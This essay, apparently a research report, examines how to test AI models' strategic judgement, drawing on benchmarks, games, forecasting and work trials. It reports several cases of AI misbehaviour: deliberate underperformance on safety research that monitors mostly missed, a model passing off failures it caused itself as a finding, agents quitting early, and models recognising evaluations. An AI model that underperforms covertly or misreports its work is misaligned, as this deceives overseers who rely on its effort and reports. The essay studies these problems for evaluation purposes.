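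Alexander describes another approach to questions about cause and effect, in which a model forecasts every combination of the circumstances that might matter. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether demand is rising or the subsidy survives, would require 1,024 forecasts, too many for a person but easy for a model. The board could then compare entering Poland with staying out while everything else stayed the same. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works, and the comparison would miss any circumstance nobody thought to include.

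Freeciv has fixed rules and computer-controlled rivals, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to markets where people adapt. But it could make forecasts of rare events easier to test. Lee and colleagues propose replaying the same position many times with different random numbers and scoring a forecast against how often the event occurs. In 1,000 replays, an event with a 1 per cent chance would happen about ten times, whereas a forecast of 0.1 per cent implies about one occurrence. A single question could then reveal an error that would otherwise take thousands of questions to detect.

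## Could a model do well on all three kinds of test and still judge badly in use?

It could, because a model might predict experts' verdicts, win strategy games and forecast accurately but still lack something else that strategists need. Epoch AI's tests show how much a model's results in a game and at work can differ. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. In the same issue, they report that six models could not do 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work well enough to take them over. Some of the tasks, such as designing graphics, need little strategy, so the contrast proves little by itself, and how the models failed is more informative.

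### Noticing problems and inventing options

In all three kinds of test, the evaluator chooses the question. A panel rates objections that somebody has already written, the rules of a game fix the legal moves, and a forecasting question names the event. The bicycle maker's directors are not given the questions or the options. One of them has to notice that Dutch sales are about to fall, or that the firm could lease bicycles to Polish delivery companies instead of choosing between a full launch and staying out. A model could give an accurate probability for every event the board asks about and still fail to suggest leasing.

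Maloo's KWBench tested whether models notice a hidden problem, and the best model passed only 28 per cent of the tasks. Epoch AI's study of its own work also gives some evidence on how well models invent options. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI described its method as picking tasks that people do regularly in their jobs, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. The staff grade the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

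In the October 2026 round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), work by the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own limit had caused them.

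*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An adviser with these habits would write up the first sensible plan for Poland and rate it above a better one from the sales director.

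The result sounds slightly worse than it is, because the remaining tasks are ones that models had not yet mastered. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks also come from a single organisation, and only some of them call for strategic judgement.

Models have shown similar habits in longer projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. When the agents reviewed their own work, they found many of the faults that the experts later raised, but added caveats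 instead of changing the design. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both stopped with more than half of one budget unspent and hours left, although they could see what remained and the instructions encouraged them to use it.

Even when a game lists the options, models may try few of them. In a test based on the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, Epoch AI let models play practice games to find a good deck of cards. The main choices were four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, giving 32 broad types of deck. Each model used one type in 50 to 100 per cent of its practice games, and newer models didn't clearly explore more. A game's final score wouldn't reveal this habit if the first deck happened to be good.

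Developers can fix some of this by changing the harness. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often got stuck at quite different scores. His remedy periodically splits the agent into several copies that keep the files but start a new conversation, then continues from whichever copy scores highest. Over 13 research and engineering tasks, this improved the average score by 66 per cent over a single run and by 44 per cent over the best of several independent runs, for the same amount of computing. Zaharia (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, also found that agents become anchored to their past attempts, and that discarding their history and restarting from the best solution so far improved results by up to 39 per cent over a single agent.

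Both methods need a score to decide which attempt is best, and the board has none for plans to enter Poland. It could still ask for options in ten separate conversations and let its directors choose, but it might get the same idea ten times. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that don't reason at length produced ideas that were similar to each other. Reasoning models' ideas were more varied, but no model proposed a null hypothesis (that a suspected effect doesn't exist) without being prompted. The business equivalent might be suggesting that a popular plan wouldn't affect profits.

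One weakness of the ratings is that the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probable ideas above novel ones. A panel grading a model's options for Poland might likewise give the most original ones lower marks. Automated graders cannot yet replace such a panel, since Evans found that they agreed only weakly with the experts.

In another large trial, described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent 12 weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. They checked results reliably when they could run the code behind them, but they produced few new ideas. About a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected a claim of their own before publishing it. A memo about Poland has no code to run, so the firm might not get reliable checking either.

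In 2026 AI produced new ideas in mathematics, where a proof could confirm them, so these findings don't show that models are incapable of original thought. But the three kinds of test don't measure whether a model can produce original ideas for a business. An evaluator could test this more directly by giving a model a firm's files from 2020, asking which decisions the directors should be considering, and having judges compare its list with the directors' own without knowing which was which. Leakage would again be a danger if the firm's later history was public.

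### General ability

High scores on all three kinds of test might also reflect only general ability. A researcher could check this by giving many models the three strategic tests and some unrelated ones, such as a geography quiz, and seeing whether scores on the strategic tests still correlate after controlling for general ability.

Suppose forecasting scores have a correlation of *a* with an index of general ability, expert-prediction scores have a correlation of *b* with it, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of *r* with each other. The correlation that general ability doesn't explain is

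remaining correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, two tests that share nothing except general ability will still have a correlation of 0.81, and the formula gives zero. If their correlation is 0.90, the formula gives 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, which would suggest a shared ability that the general index misses. With only 20 models, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.76, and models from one company are too alike to count as independent cases.

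A positive remainder might arise only because two tests share a format, such as asking for probabilities, or because one developer trained its models on both. The researcher would therefore want the remainder to be positive among all three families of test and close to zero between each of them and the geography quiz. Ideally, it would also predict which models give better advice in real use.

Nobody appears to have published this analysis for all three kinds of test. The closest result concerns forecasts about the game Freeciv, where models' rankings matched their general capability about as closely as they matched their results on ForecastBench. That gives no support to the idea of a separate forecasting ability. The Conceptual Reasoning Index gives slight support to a distinct ability, because its ranking differs from those of many other benchmarks. Games complicate the analysis because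 models' rankings differ so much from one game to the next.

There is clearer evidence that a single general score can hide large differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Hong found a much larger difference in Epoch AI's own work, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tied on the general index. Judgement could explain that difference, but so could another skill, such as graphic design, that is separate from general ability as the index measures it.

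If more capable models also give better strategic advice, a board could reasonably pick the model with the highest general score and save the cost of special tests. But if a model passes all three kinds of test because of one general ability, the board has roughly one piece of evidence instead of three. The board would also learn little about an exception such as GPT-5, which was among the strongest models of its time on most tests but neglected the new technology in the battery simulation.

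### Training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score without improving its judgement. If it trains a model on thousands of memos that a panel has rated, the model may learn to include a paragraph on price cuts because panels like one, whether or not a price war is likely. A developer can also overfit by accident. Suppose it makes 50 equally good versions of a model, and their scores on a test vary by luck with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best version will score about 4.5 points above the average. If the developer advertises that score, the extra 4.5 points will disappear on a new test.

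New questions of the same kind can expose good luck but not every kind of overfitting. Most questions on some prediction markets resolve as "no", so a model that has learned to lean towards "no" will do well on new ones too. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, therefore suggests improving a model on one set of tests and checking it on another that is different enough for its errors to be largely unrelated. For example, a developer could work on expert prediction and games and leave out forecasting. If the model improved a lot on the first two but not at forecasting, it would probably have learned the tests. The developer could then repeat this, leaving out a different kind of test.

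The drawback of this method is that a held-out test gradually stops being held out. Each time the developer changes the training in response to a disappointing forecasting score, the next score becomes less informative. Greenblatt would use tests that take few resources for everyday work and save the more accurate, resource-intensive ones for occasional checks. The comparison also has to account for general ability, since ordinary training might improve all three scores at once.

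Forecasting is an especially useful test because it calls on many of the abilities a strategist needs, yet evaluators can check the results. Greenblatt imagines a model that has never been trained to forecast. The evaluator gives it a huge amount of computing power and asks it to forecast as accurately as it can. A capable model should work out how to train a copy of itself for the task, decide which sources and methods deserve the most effort, and combine the results. It should also allow for differences between the copy's training data and the test data. Success would show that the model can organise an unfamiliar and uncertain project, whereas a model trained on forecasting questions might succeed just by learning a few rules that work on them.

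Very few outsiders could run this test on a commercial model, because they would need to know what the developer had used in training. Forecasting questions are attractive training material because events supply the answers. Old forecasts and advice on forecasting are also common on the web, so "never trained to forecast" can only mean that nobody rewarded the model for accurate forecasts. Greenblatt thinks it might be reasonable to train the final version on everything, including material previously kept for tests. That would leave no untouched test for the version that people use, so the developer would need to know beforehand that small changes in training don't cause trouble.

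His other proposal is for work that people can't check properly. Developers could vary the quality of their oversight during training and see how the model's work changes. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model on strategic memos. Graders spend ten minutes on each memo for the first version, an hour for the second and a day for the third. Experts then spend a week checking a small sample from each version.

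| Grading time per memo in training | Quality, if better grading soon stops mattering | Quality, if it goes on mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 70 | 50 |
| One hour | 74 | 65 |
| One day | 75 | 80 |

The third version has the higher score in the last column, but its results depend more on the graders. Its training probably also rewarded faults that don't show up in a day's work, and those faults will matter most on questions that nobody can check. The middle column is more reassuring because the model would probably behave much the same if its graders had been somewhat better or worse.

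Greenblatt would like a graph that relates the model's behaviour to four things: how hard a task is to check, how long it takes, how good the oversight was in training, and how long the training tasks were. He doesn't expect the measurements to be that clean. He also suggests choosing a training method using weak oversight, then evaluating the result with stronger oversight. If the score falls by more than ordinary grading errors would explain, the developer has selected a method that fools the weaker graders. These proposals have no results yet, and he expects the work to be a mess if a developer has only a few months for it.

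### Effort and awareness of being tested

A model may also have good judgement and not use it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on AI's capabilities. The model didn't say it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect this. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

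The finding concerns research on AI, but a board could face a similar problem. Suppose the bicycle maker asks a model how to move production from the Netherlands to Poland and dismiss 200 people. If the model has doubts about the plan, it might list obstacles that don't exist or stop looking for solutions too soon. Its forecasting record wouldn't reveal this, because few forecasting questions involve helping with something the model objects to.

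Models may also recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. This doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour, and strategy tests have a different purpose. But strategy tests are easy to recognise, because forecasting questions come with deadlines and precise rules for settling them, and games set tasks, such as leading ancient Scythia, that rarely come up in real work.

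Test awareness can't explain a high score on a prospective forecasting test. A model that knows it is being tested can hide its ability, but that knowledge doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet, so a good record on such events shows that it can forecast. It may still not make the same effort when a board asks for advice. An evaluator could study this with matched requests, as OpenAI did. The evaluator would ask for the same memo once as an exercise and once as real work, or once for a purpose the model might dislike and once for a neutral one. Graders would then compare the memos without knowing which was which.

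A model that was deliberately deceiving its owners might also recognise the matched requests as a test. Greenblatt mentions examining a model's internal reasoning and misleading it about the test, if necessary by building a fake world for the model. His plan for testing judgement assumes that other work has dealt with scheming and that models don't behave very differently when they recognise a test.

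### Work trials and limited trust

The tests are still useful despite these weaknesses, and combining them can help if they fail in different ways. Suppose half of all models have good judgement, and that a good model passes each of three tests 80 per cent of the time, while a bad one passes 30 per cent of the time. If the results are independent, a model that passes all three has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If the tests are so alike that a model passes all of them or none, the chance is only 73 per cent. The three kinds of test have some different weaknesses. An expert panel can make the same mistakes as the model, a problem that forecasting tests avoid by scoring answers against actual events. Games can include several rivals who adapt to the model, which forecasting tests lack.

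All three kinds of test still don't measure how well a model discovers problems and options, so the firm would also need to see the model at work. In a work trial, people give a model real tasks from the job they may want it to do, check the results and give it more responsibility if it does well. The bicycle maker could start by asking for advice on stock orders for Dutch dealers, and would learn within weeks whether the advice was good. It might then ask the model which dealers to drop, and later let the model design a trial launch in one Polish city. At each stage, the firm could ask the model both what to do and what the firm had failed to consider.

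Small decisions are also numerous. Telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one takes nearly 400 cases for each adviser, and a firm may place that many stock orders but won't enter that many markets. It could randomly assign each order to the model or a manager. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used random assignment to compare two models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A program's running time is easy to measure, but the quality of strategic advice is not, so a trial of such advice would need either a similar measure or graders the firm trusts.

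Trials can cover large projects if AI works quickly. Greenblatt considers systems that work at 50 times human speed and would be in charge for months. A trial one-fifth as long could include a project that would take people several years, and the developer would only have to extrapolate by a factor of five. He thinks checking the result is still the harder problem.

He also points out that work trials reveal more about people than about AI. An employer who watches a new manager for three months can infer how they will handle other tasks, because the employer knows from long experience which abilities and habits go together in people. For example, someone who plans a launch well would probably notice a broken survey link. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment shows that the same inference is unsafe for a model, so a firm should test each new responsibility separately rather than assume that success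 in the previous one will carry over.

Even limited trust therefore depends on several assumptions. The tests' errors must be at least partly independent, and the developer must not have trained the model on the tests. The model must show the same effort and honesty in use as it did in the trial. The firm must use the same model and harness that it tested, or retest after an update. Somebody must be able to recognise bad advice early enough to respond, and each new responsibility must be similar enough to the last for past success to be evidence of how the model will do.

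The firm must also be able to survive a mistake at every stage. It can reverse a decision to open a shop in Poznań by closing the shop, but not a decision to sell its Dutch factory to pay for a Polish one. Even a long run of good advice on stock orders doesn't come close to testing the model's judgement on a decision of that kind.
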